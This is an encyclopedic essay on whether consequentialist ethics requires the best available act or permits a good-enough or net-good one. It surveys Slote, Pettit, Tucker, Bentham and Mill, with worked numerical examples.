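# Satisficing and Optimising in Consequentialist Ethics: Must an Acceptable Plan Be the Best Available?

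## How consequentialists judge an act, and where the line can be drawn

Consequentialism is the family of moral theories in which the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. The best known is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who judged acts by the happiness and suffering they cause. Consequentialists disagree about how good an outcome must be for the act to be acceptable.

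The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* describes a person with a free evening who could watch television, volunteer at a food bank, or do still more good by delivering medical aid in Africa. If only the best option is acceptable, watching television and volunteering are both wrong. If an option only has to be good enough, volunteering may well be acceptable. If it only has to do more good than harm, a pleasant evening of television that hurts nobody is acceptable too.

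### Options, outcomes and utility

An option is an act that the agent (the person choosing) could perform at the time, and its outcome is whatever would follow. Philosophers often take the outcome to be the whole resulting world. In *Act utilitarianism*, Eggleston (2014) imagines an agent with seven possible acts and ranks the seven worlds that would result by the well-being they contain. Every creature's well-being counts, at any place and any time. Eggleston notes that Plato's dialogues still please and displease students, so the value of some acts from more than two thousand years ago is not yet final.

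"Utility" is the usual name for what such a ranking measures. Philosophers mostly use the word for well-being, as Hooker notes in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (2020), though they dispute whether well-being is pleasure, the fulfilment of desires, or a longer list of goods. Some consequentialists also value equality, or give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. A utility function represents any of these views by assigning a number to each outcome. The question of how much utility is enough arises whichever function a consequentialist prefers.

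An agent rarely knows what her act will lead to, so consequentialists must also choose whether to judge acts by what actually happens or by what was likely to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of Alice, who buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. Alice acted wrongly if we judge her act by its actual consequences, but not if we judge it by the consequences she could reasonably expect. Some utilitarians accept that she acted wrongly but add that nobody should blame her.

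Expected value makes the idea of likely consequences exact. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Hooker's illustration is an act with a 40% chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60% chance of one worth −3:

(0.4 × 5) + (0.6 × −3) = 2 − 1.8 = 0.2

The act's expected value is slightly positive, even though it has a six in ten chance of doing harm. Anyone who accepts acts for doing more good than harm therefore has to say whether they mean expected or actual value. It is also debatable whether the probabilities should come from the agent's own beliefs, the beliefs of people around her, or the evidence available at the time. Hooker regards the choice between actual and expected value as unsettled. The three standards compared here work with either.

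### Two claims inside the standard theory

Eggleston defines act utilitarianism as the view that an act is right, meaning permissible, exactly when no alternative open to the agent would have produced more well-being overall. In his 1984 paper *Satisficing Consequentialism*, the American philosopher Michael Slote pointed out that standard theories of this kind combine two claims. The outcome claim is that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. The best-only claim is that an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of every alternative, and wrong otherwise.

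The best-only claim entails the outcome claim. If the best-only claim is true, the values of the available outcomes determine the status of every act, and promises, motives and rules matter only through their effects.

The outcome claim does not entail the best-only claim. Suppose a rule says that an act is right if its outcome is worth more than 50. This rule fits the outcome claim because it judges acts only by the value of their consequences. But it permits an act worth 60 when one worth 100 was available, which the best-only claim forbids.

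The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism splits classic utilitarianism further, into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. One of these claims is maximising. The entry contrasts the best consequences with those that are "merely satisfactory or an improvement over the status quo", which are the two alternatives to the maximising standard.

Slote's division also shows which objections a lower standard could answer. Critics say that consequentialists permit too much, for example by allowing a surgeon to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. This objection concerns the outcome claim, so a consequentialist who replaces the best-only claim with a "good enough" standard still has to answer it, since the outcome in which five people live may be more than good enough. Critics also say that consequentialists demand too much,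 and the best-only claim is a plausible source of those demands.

### Six options and three standards

Suppose an agent has six options. The numbers give the net value of each outcome, with doing nothing as the zero point.

| Option | A | B | C | D | Do nothing | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 | 85 | 60 | 5 | 0 | −10 |

- An optimiser requires the agent to choose A.
- A satisficer asks for any option that is good enough, so if the line falls at 50, then A, B or C will do.
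- A person who holds the net-good standard asks for an option that does more good than harm, and so accepts A, B, C or D.

E fails all three standards. They differ most over D, which leaves the world barely better than inaction would and forgoes 95 units of value that the agent could have produced. Doing nothing has a value of exactly zero, so it does no more good than harm and, on a strict reading, fails the net-good standard. It also fails under the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls progressive consequentialism, whose defenders, Elliot and Jamieson, hold that people ought to make the world better than it would be if they did nothing. Deciding where a satisficer should set the line is harder, and 50 is only an illustration.

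"Best" in the optimiser's rule means the best of the agent's options. Eggleston stresses this in reply to the complaint that nobody can ever finish maximising because there is always more good to do. The agent in the table need not produce a world worth 500 if none of her options would produce one. So an act can change from wrong to right while its outcome stays the same. If A becomes unavailable, an optimiser who condemned B will now require it. On the net-good standard, B is acceptable whether or not A is available.

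An act is required, or obligatory, when it is the only permissible option, as A is for the optimiser. If B were also worth 100, the optimiser would permit both A and B and require neither, although the agent would still have to choose one of them. An act is submaximal when its outcome is worse than that of some available alternative. With the values in the table, B, C, D, doing nothing and E are all submaximal.

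Common sense also recognises supererogatory acts, which go beyond the call of duty. Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) describes such an act as one "which it would be good to do, but not wrong not to do". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) traces the word to the Latin for paying out more than is due, and dates the modern debate to a 1958 article by J. O. Urmson. Philosophers had generally sorted acts into the obligatory, the permitted and the prohibited. Urmson objected that when a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, his act fits none of these categories, because it is far better than a merely permitted act but nobody could have demanded it.

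An optimiser cannot count any act as exceeding duty. To exceed duty, an act must be better than some other permissible act, and on the optimising view all permissible acts are tied for best. A satisficer who sets the line at 50 can say that A exceeds duty, because C would also have been permissible and A is better.

Turri, in *Satisficing*, argues from this that ordinary morality is committed to satisficing. Most people think it is permissible to give 5% of one's income to famine relief, and also that giving 50% would be better. This counts against optimising but does not establish satisficing, since people may excuse the 5% donor because giving half would cost her so much, rather than because 5% does enough good. The table does not help us decide between these explanations, because it lists the total value of each outcome but not the agent's own share of the cost.

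### A criterion of rightness and a way of choosing

A criterion of rightness states what makes an act permissible, while a decision procedure is a method for choosing what to do. Critics have often confused the two, complaining that utilitarians expect people to calculate every consequence of every act for everyone, which is impossible. Bentham had already rejected that idea, writing that nobody should expect his calculus to be "strictly pursued previously to every moral judgment". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with golf, where the laws of physics govern the flight of the ball but the player need not work out the forces. It also gives the example of investment, where total return determines how good an investment is, but an investor may still do best by buying an index fund and leaving it alone.

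Hooker explains why calculating expected values would be a poor everyday method. The agent may not know all her options, their possible consequences, or how good or probable those consequences are, and finding out takes time and money. Hooker imagines choosing between two inexpensive bicycles for the ride to work. A buyer who researches the choice for months, and loses 45 minutes every working day by walking in the meantime, gives up more than the difference between the bicycles could be worth. People also tend to underestimate the harm that others will suffer from acts that benefit themselves. And if everyone knew that their neighbours would steal or break promises whenever they calculated that it would do more good, people would trust each other less and spend much of their effort protecting themselves. For these reasons nearly all consequentialists recommend that people mostly follow familiar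 rules against violence, theft, lying and promise-breaking.

"Settling for good enough" can describe either a procedure for choosing an act or a criterion for judging it. A buyer who takes the first decent bicycle is using it as a procedure. An optimiser can approve of her choice, because buying at once probably has the best outcome when the time and effort of further searching are counted. Eggleston quotes the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who says the best sense one can make of satisficing is "maximization under constraints of time and information costs". On that reading, the satisficer and the optimiser agree about what is right.

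Satisficing consequentialism proper is a claim about the criterion. To isolate it, suppose the agent in the table knows all six values for certain and chooses C. The optimiser says she has acted wrongly, and the satisficer disagrees.

### The demandingness objection

The main motive for lowering the line is the demandingness objection, the complaint that a moral theory requires too much sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man whose old shoes are dirty but serviceable and who wants to spend $100 on a new pair, when a charity could use the money to save a life. Giving the money away has the better outcome, so on the optimising view buying the shoes is wrong. Most people think that the gift would be admirable and the purchase permissible. The same reasoning applies to each further $100. Singer, writing about the refugees from East Bengal in 1971, followed it to the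 point where giving more would cause the giver and his dependents as much suffering as it relieved. That would leave him in nearly the material circumstances of a refugee.

Singer accepts this conclusion and sees it as a criticism of ordinary standards. His argument starts from a case that few people dispute, in which a passer-by can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond but will muddy his clothes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands points out that this case may support a much stronger duty to give than most people acknowledge, but not a duty to maximise. That would need a starting case in which the rescuer must lose both legs to save the child, or die to save two children, and there is no such agreement about those cases.

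Some consequentialists reply by distinguishing the criterion that makes an act right from the procedure people should use to choose. People who try to follow a very demanding rule will often give up, so they may do more good by adopting a milder one. According to the same entry, this reply is incomplete because it makes only the procedure less demanding. The man who buys the shoes has still done wrong by the criterion, while the objectors think he is permitted to buy them.

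A satisficer can tell him so if his act does enough good, and Turri suggests that a $100 donation might be enough. Whether a lower line makes consequentialism less demanding is open to dispute. Case argues in *Rethinking Demandingness* that satisficing consequentialism is no less demanding than the maximising kind. The table shows one difficulty. If choosing any of A, B or C would kill the agent, a satisficer who draws the line at 50 and looks only at the value of outcomes must still require her to choose one of them.

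## Reasons for settling for less than the best

Some arguments for a lower standard don't depend on how much the agent must sacrifice. The oldest comes from economics and concerns the resources needed to find out which option is best.

### The cost of searching

In the 1950s the American economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisfice", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", for what people and firms do when they cannot work out the best option. As Byron explains in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, Simon objected that the standard theory of rational choice calls for calculating skills no human has. A maximiser needs the expected value of every option, whereas Simon's agent only sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. An outcome is satisfactory if it reaches her "aspiration level".

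| Step | Maximiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List every available option | Set an aspiration level |
| 2 | List the possible outcomes of each option, with their probabilities | Examine one option |
| 3 | Give each outcome a number | Sort its possible outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory |
| 4 | Calculate the expected value of each option | Take the option if all its possible outcomes are satisfactory, and otherwise examine another |
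| 5 | Choose the option with the highest expected value | If the search goes on too long, lower the aspiration level and continue |

The satisficer needs no probabilities, but ignoring them can lead her to pass up an option that is almost certain to be better. Suppose a traveller will be satisfied with any arrival before noon. The slow train always gets in at 11.50. The fast train gets in at 9.00 on 99 days out of 100 and at 12.05 on the other day. Only the slow train guarantees a satisfactory outcome, so by Simon's rule she takes it, however useful the free morning would be.

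Simon offered satisficing as a better standard of rationality as well as a better description of how people choose. If rationality required maximising, almost everything people do would be irrational, because they can seldom maximise. Byron reports the replies that a standard can be an ideal people approach more or less closely, and that maximisers can account for limits on time and information, as Goodin did.

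A search problem shows how much the second reply can explain. A seller receives offers one at a time, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and pays 0.02 to inspect each one. She knows all this and wants the highest expected proceeds after costs.

Suppose she has an offer worth r, which stays open while she looks further. The chance that the next offer beats it is 1 − r. If the next offer does beat it, the improvement is (1 − r)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain from one more look:

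(1 − r) × (1 − r)/2 = (1 − r)²/2

Another look is worth the price as long as this gain exceeds 0.02. The two are equal when (1 − r)² = 0.04, which makes r = 0.8. The prospects are the same after every refusal, so her best rule is to accept the first offer of at least 0.8. Other levels do worse:

| Accept the first offer of at least | Average number inspected | Average search cost | Average offer accepted | Net result |
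|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.00 | 0.995 | −1.005 |

A seller who holds out for a nearly perfect offer ends up worse off than if she had never put anything up for sale. But if she roughly guesses the right level, and lands anywhere between 0.7 and 0.85, her expected loss is smaller than the price of one inspection. Real sellers usually have to guess, because they seldom know how offers are distributed and so cannot calculate the best level.

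The seller who stops at 0.8 follows the satisficer's procedure by fixing a level and taking the first offer that reaches it. She is also maximising, because no other rule has a higher expected result. Dreier (2004), in *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't*, makes this point about Hannah, who is selling her house and decides in advance to take the first bid above $200,000, even if it is a bid of $205,000 on the first day. Dreier has never found an example of rational satisficing that defenders of maximising could not accommodate in a similar way.

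The time and effort of searching for the best option therefore support satisficing only as a decision procedure. To challenge optimising as a criterion of rightness, a satisficer needs a case in which someone knowingly refuses a better option and still acts acceptably.

### Refusing a better option

Simon thought that a firm aware of several options above its aspiration level would choose the best of them. Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, goes further than Simon and argues that a person can reasonably turn down a better option that is readily available.

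Slote's everyday example is an afternoon snack. You have had a good lunch and are neither hungry nor full. Your company keeps free snacks in a refrigerator beside your desk, and you know you would enjoy one. You are not on a diet, short of time or worried about spoiling your dinner. You still don't take one, because you are fine as you are. Slote thinks that most people often do this and that it is not irrational. It also differs from asceticism, because an ascetic tries to keep his enjoyments low, while the moderate person wants more of them up to a point.

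A critic could answer that someone who declines the snack does not regard it as a good. Slote therefore gives an example with more at stake. A fairy-tale hero is granted one wish and asks for enough money to keep himself and his family comfortable for life. He knows that he would be better off with more, but he keeps to his request when asked if he is sure. Fairy tales often moralise about human folly, yet they do not generally present this hero as a fool.

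The house sale can also become a case of knowingly taking less. Suppose a buyer makes a firm offer that the seller considers good enough. The buyer thinks the seller may be out of town for a few days and is in no hurry for an answer, so the seller could wait for a higher bid at no risk, but he accepts at once. In a footnote, however, Slote considers firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 on the table together, and sees nothing to stop a moderate seller from taking the $90,000. Such a seller dislikes striving for more than he needs, which Slote calls "grubbing", but accepting the higher of two existing offers requires no striving. He also cannot be certain that he will never need the extra $10,000. Slote's concession that a moderate seller need not refuse a better offer he already has is significant, because it leaves the argument depending mainly on the examples of the snack and the wish.

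Slote's 1984 paper gives moral counterparts to these examples. A hotel manager gives a stranded family free accommodation and picks the first suitable room on the list without looking for the best one. A dying warrior is granted one wish for the family he leaves behind, and he asks that they be comfortably off, though he could ask for more. The manager may be saving time, but the warrior's choice is harder for an optimiser to explain, because a larger wish would take no longer to make.

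The warrior also differs from the person who declines a snack, who gives up only their own pleasure, as people generally have the right to do. The warrior forgoes something on behalf of his family, who might reasonably wish he had asked for more. Slote nevertheless sees a close parallel between personal choice and morality. He says that ordinary people sometimes do less good for others than they could, even when doing more would require no extra sacrifice and violate nobody's rights, and that common-sense morality does not condemn them. He concludes that a consequentialist can consistently call an act right when its outcome is very good and close enough to the best.

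Some critics suspect that the moderate person has a hidden motive. Philip Pettit suggested that the hero might be afraid of offending the wish-granter, or of being spoiled by wealth, in which case he is still choosing what he thinks is best for himself. Slote agrees that this is possible but sees no reason to assume it is always true. He compares the assumption to psychological egoism, the theory that people always pursue their own good even when they seem to sacrifice it. A powerful enough psychology might one day confirm either claim, but until then he thinks we should take moderation, like altruism, at face value.

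Another critic might say that the person who declines the snack is maximising the satisfaction of his preferences, since he prefers to go without it. Slote replies that what a person most wants is not the same as what benefits him. Otherwise, a man who gives his life for others because he prefers that they live would be pursuing his own greatest good.

Moderation may also be less closely connected with satisficing than these examples suggest. Byron reports an objection from the philosopher David Schmidtz, who points out that the opposite of moderate is immoderate, not maximising. Someone who finds three dozen cookies a satisfactory serving would be satisficing without being moderate. A maximiser may stop at a moderate amount because getting more would take too much time.

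### Pettit's two theses

Pettit replied to Slote in the same 1984 symposium with two theses. According to thesis A, satisficing can be rational when it has useful by-products. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The way in which an agent chooses has effects of its own, beyond the value of the option she ends up with.
2. Some effects of satisficing are good. The agent saves time and computation, for example, or acquires a habit of moderation that makes her life go better.
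3. These by-products can be worth more than the value she gives up by taking a lesser option.
4. She can therefore have a good reason to satisfice.

According to thesis B, it is irrational to satisfice without a reason of this sort:

1. The agent knows of two options and judges one of them to be better.
2. She therefore has a reason to choose the better one over the other.
3. The lesser option is good enough, which is a reason to choose it. But the better option is good enough too, so this is no reason to choose the lesser one in preference to it.
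4. Choosing the lesser option has no by-products that would make up the difference.
5. She therefore has a reason to prefer the better option and none to prefer the lesser one, and it is irrational for her to choose the lesser one.

An optimiser can accept thesis A without changing their view, because once the by-products are included, the agent in the first argument is choosing the option with the best total result, just as the seller does when she stops at 0.8.

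Thesis B is the serious challenge. Byron illustrates the difficulty with a drinker who has a bottle of Zinfandel and a bottle of Shiraz and prefers the Zinfandel. His preference when he chooses presumably reflects all his reasons, so it is hard to see how the Shiraz could become a rational choice merely by being satisfactory.

Pettit also objected to satisficers who define "good enough" by closeness to the best available outcome. To know that an option is, say, 90% as good as the best, the agent must first find out how good the best one is. She does all the work of maximising and then gives up the benefit. She therefore cannot claim to save effort, the most obvious by-product in thesis A, though a satisficer with a fixed level still can.

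Slote makes two replies to thesis B. He first denies that a rational choice always requires a reason to prefer one option to another. Otherwise, a person facing two equally good options would be stuck like Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. The example is too weak for his purpose, because in Pettit's case there is a reason to choose the better option and no opposing reason.

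Slote's second reply is that the moderate person does have a reason. Great wealth is far more than she needs or cares about, and for her this counts in favour of moderate wealth. The reason will not appeal to a maximiser, but Slote notes that reasons of honour do not appeal to an egoist either, and that does not make them illusory. The moderate person still prefers the better option when other things are equal, and she would choose great wealth over dire poverty.

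This answers Pettit more directly, by rejecting the third step of his argument. But it may not help a consequentialist, because Slote himself describes the moderate person's reasons for taking less as "non-consequentialist". If the smaller wish is rational because of such reasons, its rationality cannot support a moral theory in which only the values of outcomes matter.

The same difficulty appears in Slote's answer to the related charge that the moderate person is weak-willed. The philosopher Donald Davidson described weakness of will as intentionally doing one thing while believing another would be better. Slote replies that the moderate person believes only that the other choice would have had a better result for her. She can still coherently think that she chose in the best way, since many moral theories distinguish the best act from the act with the best results. But a consequentialist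 who adopts this distinction has to explain what makes an act best if its results do not.

### Satisficing without a competing reason

*How to think about satisficing* (Tucker, 2016) argues that the two sides have partly been talking past each other, because people knowingly choose a lesser option in two different ways. Mary wants as much of the good as she can get but takes less because of something else she cares about, such as another person's rights. Tucker calls her a motivated submaximiser. Suzy does not particularly want as much as she can get. She takes the lesser option because it gives her enough, which is all she wanted. Tucker counts only Suzy as a satisficer.

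Tucker considers only situations in which the agent knows exactly what her options are and how they rank, so that ignorance can't explain why she chooses a lesser option. Here a satisficer must aim for less of a good than she could get, and must choose a lesser option because it meets that aim. She must also want that amount purely for its own sake, so a person who settles for moderate pleasure today in order to have the most pleasure over her lifetime is still an optimiser.

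Tucker identifies four familiar motives for submaximising: a special tie to particular people, a moral constraint such as the rule against violating rights, a conflict between goods that cannot be compared, and the absence of any best option. Many philosophers accept at least one of these. He then argues that the published defences of satisficing support motivated submaximisation at least as well. On his reading, even Slote's moderate person is like Mary, because she has a standing reason to choose the best and weighs against it the fact that she does not need it. If so, Slote and Pettit agree that a person needs a competing reason to turn down the better option, but disagree about whether "I don't need it" is one.

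Tucker wants to defend Suzy, who settles for less than the best with no competing reason. The objection to her rests on two premises. The first is that an agent always has some reason to choose the better of two options. The second is that, given this reason, the agent may choose the worse option only if something counts against the better one. Tucker accepts the first premise and rejects the second.

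He rejects it because reasons can have two kinds of strength. A reason has requiring strength if it would be inappropriate to ignore it when nothing outweighs it. The pain of an operation has this strength, so a patient should avoid the pain unless, for instance, the operation will save her life. A reason has justifying strength if it makes a choice appropriate when nothing outweighs it. The pleasure of a snack justifies eating it, unless that would leave a hungry child with nothing. Tucker suggests that some reasons justify without requiring, so a person can disregard them even when nothing counts against them.

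Tucker then proposes a principle he calls Asymmetry, on which the extra value of a better option justifies choosing it, but requires choosing it only if the alternative is not good enough. Suppose the threshold for good enough is 50 and the agent is choosing between outcomes worth 40 and 30. Since 30 is not enough, the extra 10 units both justify and require choosing 40. If the outcomes are worth 100 and 60, the extra 40 units justify choosing 100 but do not require it, so the agent may take 60 even with no competing reason. Asymmetry denies the second premise, so a critic who simply asserts that premise assumes what he set out to prove. The most impressive defence of the premise that Tucker finds in the satisficing literature is Shelly Kagan's remark that merely justifying reasons are hard to imagine and hard to understand.

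Another objection is that a satisficer has no reason to turn down the best. Tucker replies with a choice between lives containing 9,000,000 and 9,000,001 units of well-being. Nine million units are an excellent reason to choose the first life, and any reason that justifies choosing it also justifies passing over the second. The second life also contains those nine million units, so they are an equally good reason to choose it, but he sees nothing odd in that. If a utilitarian can give 50 units of well-being to either Joe or Jack, the same gain justifies either choice. The cases differ, however, because Joe and Jack would benefit equally, whereas one of the two lives is better. Tucker's reply is therefore only as strong as Asymmetry, the principle that makes the extra unit optional.

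Tucker also answers the charge that satisficers frustrate their own ends. Choosing 9,000,000 units frustrates a person's ultimate aim if that aim is the best possible life, but not if it is a life of at least 9,000,000 units.

These replies show that satisficing in the strict sense is coherent. Tucker claims no more for it and knows of no good argument in its favour. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum similarly notes that its advocates generally claim only that satisficing is not irrational. Dreier thinks that ethical satisficing is defensible although rational satisficing is not, and he appeals to supererogation to explain the difference. But the better act may be optional because it requires a sacrifice from the agent, as with Turri's 5% donor. Tucker likewise denies that supererogation shows that anyone may refuse the better option when nothing counts against it.

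Consequentialists cannot use all four of Tucker's motives for submaximising. If they judge acts only by an impartial ranking of outcomes, they cannot appeal to a constraint or a special tie that is independent of the ranking. They can still appeal to the absence of a best option, because that is a fact about the ranking itself.

### When there is no best option

Suppose a genie offers to give your life any amount of well-being you name. Whatever amount you name, you could have named a higher one. In *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)*, Tucker calls this an Ever Better Situation, meaning one in which every option is worse than some other.

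An optimiser has to call every possible wish wrong, because whatever number of units n you wish for, you could have wished for n + 1. Refusing the offer is also wrong, because any positive wish would have been better. The optimiser's criterion therefore leaves you no permissible option, and it puts a wish for one unit in the same category as a wish for a billion.

Roy Sorensen accepts a similar conclusion about rationality, holding that any choice in such a situation is irrational. Tucker disagrees, arguing that if you want your life to be as good as possible, it is sensible to name some very high number, even an arbitrary one, because that is certainly better than sending the genie away. He infers that the existence of a better option here does not imply that there was a more appropriate choice. That seems right, but an optimiser who agrees has to make an exception to the best-only claim,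 since he now permits an act when a better one was available.

In a 1983 article quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), the American philosopher John Pollock described a version that unfolds over time. Ordinary fine wine improves for some years and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever. On any given day, it would be better to wait until tomorrow to drink it. But if you live forever and always wait, you never drink the wine, which is the only outcome worse than drinking it too soon. Considering the whole future doesn't help an optimiser, because there is no best day to open the bottle. Someone who decides beforehand how good the wine has to be will open it on the day it reaches that quality.

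Philosophers of religion face the same problem when they ask which world God would create. *Creation, Actualization, and God's Choice Among Possible Worlds* (Kraay, 2008) sets out three views about the worlds God could create: there is exactly one best world, there are infinitely many better and better worlds, or there are infinitely many worlds that no other world surpasses. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz believed in a single best world and held that if there were none, a perfectly good God would have created nothing.

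Adams (1972), in *Must God Create the Best?*, sees no good reason to believe that there is a best possible world. If there is none, he says, it would be unreasonable to think less of God for creating a world that is not as good as some other. Adams points out that God could not have avoided choosing a lesser option by creating nothing, because having no created world would surely be worse than some of the worlds God could have made.

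In his main argument, Adams assumes that there is a best world but argues that God could still create a lesser one without fault. He imagines a world whose creatures would not exist in the best world, have lives worth living, and are at least as happy as they would be in any other world where they could exist. These creatures have no grounds for complaint. Neither do those of the best world, because they never exist and God can have no obligation to merely possible beings. The choice also need not reveal a flaw in God's character, because it may come from grace, which Adams defines as a disposition to love that does not depend on the merit of the person loved.

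Tucker reads Adams's argument as a defence of motivated submaximisation, which is settling for less than the best because of a competing consideration, in this case grace. The argument does not help a satisficing consequentialist, since Adams says that anyone who judges God by an act-utilitarian standard must expect the best world. Adams's aside about there being no best world is more troubling for the optimiser, because it needs no premise about grace or rights.

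A satisficer with a fixed threshold can easily answer the genie. If 50 units are enough, any wish for 50 or more is permissible and any smaller wish is wrong. She never has to compare a wish with the best one, so it does not matter that none exists. A threshold of 90% of the best would be useless here, because there is no best value to calculate it from. The fixed threshold does permit a wish for exactly 50 when a billion would be just as easy to ask for, but it makes at least some of the options right.

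The fixed line also fails in other cases. Suppose the genie will grant only wishes from an endless numbered list, and wish number n is worth 50 − 50/n units. The first is worth 0, the second 25 and the hundredth 49.5, and the values rise towards 50 without reaching it. If "good enough" means at least 50, every wish on the list is wrong, and so is refusing to wish. It would not help satisficers to add that the agent should take the best available option when nothing reaches the line, because the list has no best option. The satisficer, like the optimiser, must then condemn whatever the agent does.

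She could lower the line to 45, which would make the tenth wish and all later ones permissible. But for any fixed line above zero, a similar list can approach that line without reaching it. Tenenbaum formulates a more flexible general rule. In each set of options, some option is good enough that the agent may choose it or anything at least as good, even if the set contains something better. The line can therefore differ between sets. In this example the ceiling is 50, so a satisficer can set the line at 90% of it, which is 45. The genie's first offer has no ceiling, so only a fixed line gives an answer there. A satisficer who wants an answer in both cases must let a wish qualify by reaching either a fixed line or a set percentage of the ceiling.

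## Net good as the standard

A satisficer must say how much good is enough, and critics can always ask why she did not draw the line a little higher or lower. The net-good standard has an obvious line at zero, because it accepts any act that does more good than harm. It is also easy to apply to a single act, because it doesn't require knowing what else the agent could have done. Software can therefore check a plan against this standard without looking for a better one. The doctrine of double effect, which says when people may cause harm as a side effect of doing good, contains a similar condition.

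### Bentham's formula and his later note

The standard seems to appear in Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), one of the founding texts of utilitarianism. Bentham wrote that the principle of utility approves or disapproves of every action according to its apparent tendency to "augment or diminish" happiness. An action conforms to the principle when it tends to increase the community's happiness more than it tends to reduce it. One may then say that people ought to do it, or at least that it is not wrong. Bentham did not mention the agent's other options here. Taken literally, the passage approves an act that adds one unit of happiness even if the agent could have added a million.

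A note Bentham wrote in July 1822 for a new edition sounds more demanding. He reported that his principle had lately also come to be called the "greatest happiness principle", and he described the greatest happiness of everyone affected as the only proper end of human action. Slote concluded that the original text states the net-good standard and the note an ordinary optimising one. Anthony Quinton and Marcus Singer also found no demand for the best option in Bentham's original statement.

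Bentham probably did not simply change his mind. Burns points out in *Happiness and Utility* that Bentham had called the greatest happiness of the greatest number the measure of right and wrong as early as 1776. In a late chapter of the 1789 book, Bentham also defines ethics as the art of directing people's actions towards "the greatest possible quantity of happiness".

Gustafsson (2018) argues in *Bentham's Binary Form of Maximizing Utilitarianism* that Bentham was an optimiser throughout, though an unusual one. Read literally, Bentham's standard makes an act wrong whenever it leads to more pain than pleasure. Suppose a sick man will suffer one unit of pain if he takes his medicine and two if he refuses it. On the literal reading, both choices are wrong. But Bentham held that prohibiting an act amounts to commanding people not to do it. If taking the medicine is wrong, the man ought to refuse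 it, so refusing it cannot also be wrong, which contradicts the literal reading.

Gustafsson's solution is to read Bentham as counting an averted pain as a pleasure and a prevented pleasure as a pain. Bentham often wrote that these come "to the same thing", and he defended punishment, which he considered an evil in itself, only where it prevents a greater evil. In a later work he said that applying the principle means comparing what people would feel if the act were done with what they would feel if it were not. By this test the man should take his medicine, because it spares him one unit of pain.

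This still compares each act with only one alternative, but it requires the best option, as the six options from the opening section show. They were worth 100 (A), 85 (B), 60 (C), 5 (D), 0 (doing nothing) and −10 (E). If the agent chooses D, she also refrains from choosing A, and Bentham regarded refraining as an act too. Choosing A would have produced 100 units instead of 5, so it was wrong to refrain. The same argument applies to every option except A, so an agent who wants to avoid all wrongdoing must choose A.

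Gustafsson has strong evidence that Bentham counted averted pains, since Bentham included the prevention of unhappiness in his definition of utility. On this reading, Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, did not hold the net-good standard. That does not refute the standard, but its defenders should not rely on his authority.

### Mill's "right in proportion"

Mill's formula in *Utilitarianism* (1861) has caused a similar dispute. He wrote that actions are "right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness", and wrong as they tend to produce the opposite. Gustafsson (2024), in *Binary act consequentialism*, observes that the formula does not mention alternatives, and takes this to suggest that Mill too compared each act with not performing it. Someone who holds the net-good standard could also cite the formula, reading it to mean that an act is right when it promotes happiness on balance.

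The words "in proportion" fit neither reading very well, because they suggest that one act can be more right than another. Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, defends a theory of this kind, in which consequentialists evaluate acts only by degree and there is no threshold an act must meet to be right.

An optimiser can point out that Mill gave the formula as a statement of the Greatest Happiness Principle. In *Remarks on Bentham's Philosophy* (1833), Mill also summed up Bentham's view as holding that the greatest possible happiness is the only fit purpose of human action. But a purpose does not by itself supply a criterion of rightness. A doctor may aim to make her patients as healthy as possible, and it does not follow that she acts wrongly whenever a patient could have been slightly healthier.

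Optimisers have more trouble explaining a passage in Mill's book on the French philosopher Auguste Comte, where he says that duty widens as society improves. Once an uncommon virtue becomes common, people count it as an obligation, while going further than most people do remains "simply meritorious". An optimiser cannot allow any act to be better than duty requires, so at least in this passage Mill was not applying the best-only claim.

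### Trivial gains and unavoidable losses

The net-good standard is a possible theory, whatever Bentham and Mill meant, and Slote raised two objections to it. One is that it accepts a trivial gain when the agent could have done far more good. For example, option D passes even though A would have produced 95 more units.

A defender might reply that D is merely acceptable and that A is still much better. That reply is reasonable if the agent would have died by choosing A. But if A and D are two buttons side by side and she presses D because it is slightly nearer, she gives up 95 units of other people's good for almost nothing, and the standard still provides no ground for calling her act wrong.

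Slote's other objection concerns situations in which every option has bad results. Suppose a flood does 120 units of damage whatever the agent chooses, so each of the six values falls by 120. A is now worth −20, B −35, C −60, D −115, doing nothing −120 and E −130. If an act is acceptable only when the resulting total is above zero, none of the six is acceptable. By this standard, an agent who chooses A and produces 100 units of relief acts wrongly, just like an agent who chooses E and adds to the damage.

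Quinton found a paradox in cases where every option reduces happiness. The agent ought not to do the least harmful act, because it reduces happiness, but she also ought to do it, because it reduces happiness less than any other act would. An optimiser avoids this paradox, because subtracting 120 from every value does not change the order of the options, and A remains the best.

### Choosing a baseline

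The flood is a problem for the standard only if "more good than harm" means a total above zero. Good and harm can also mean changes from a baseline, which a defender of the standard must then specify.

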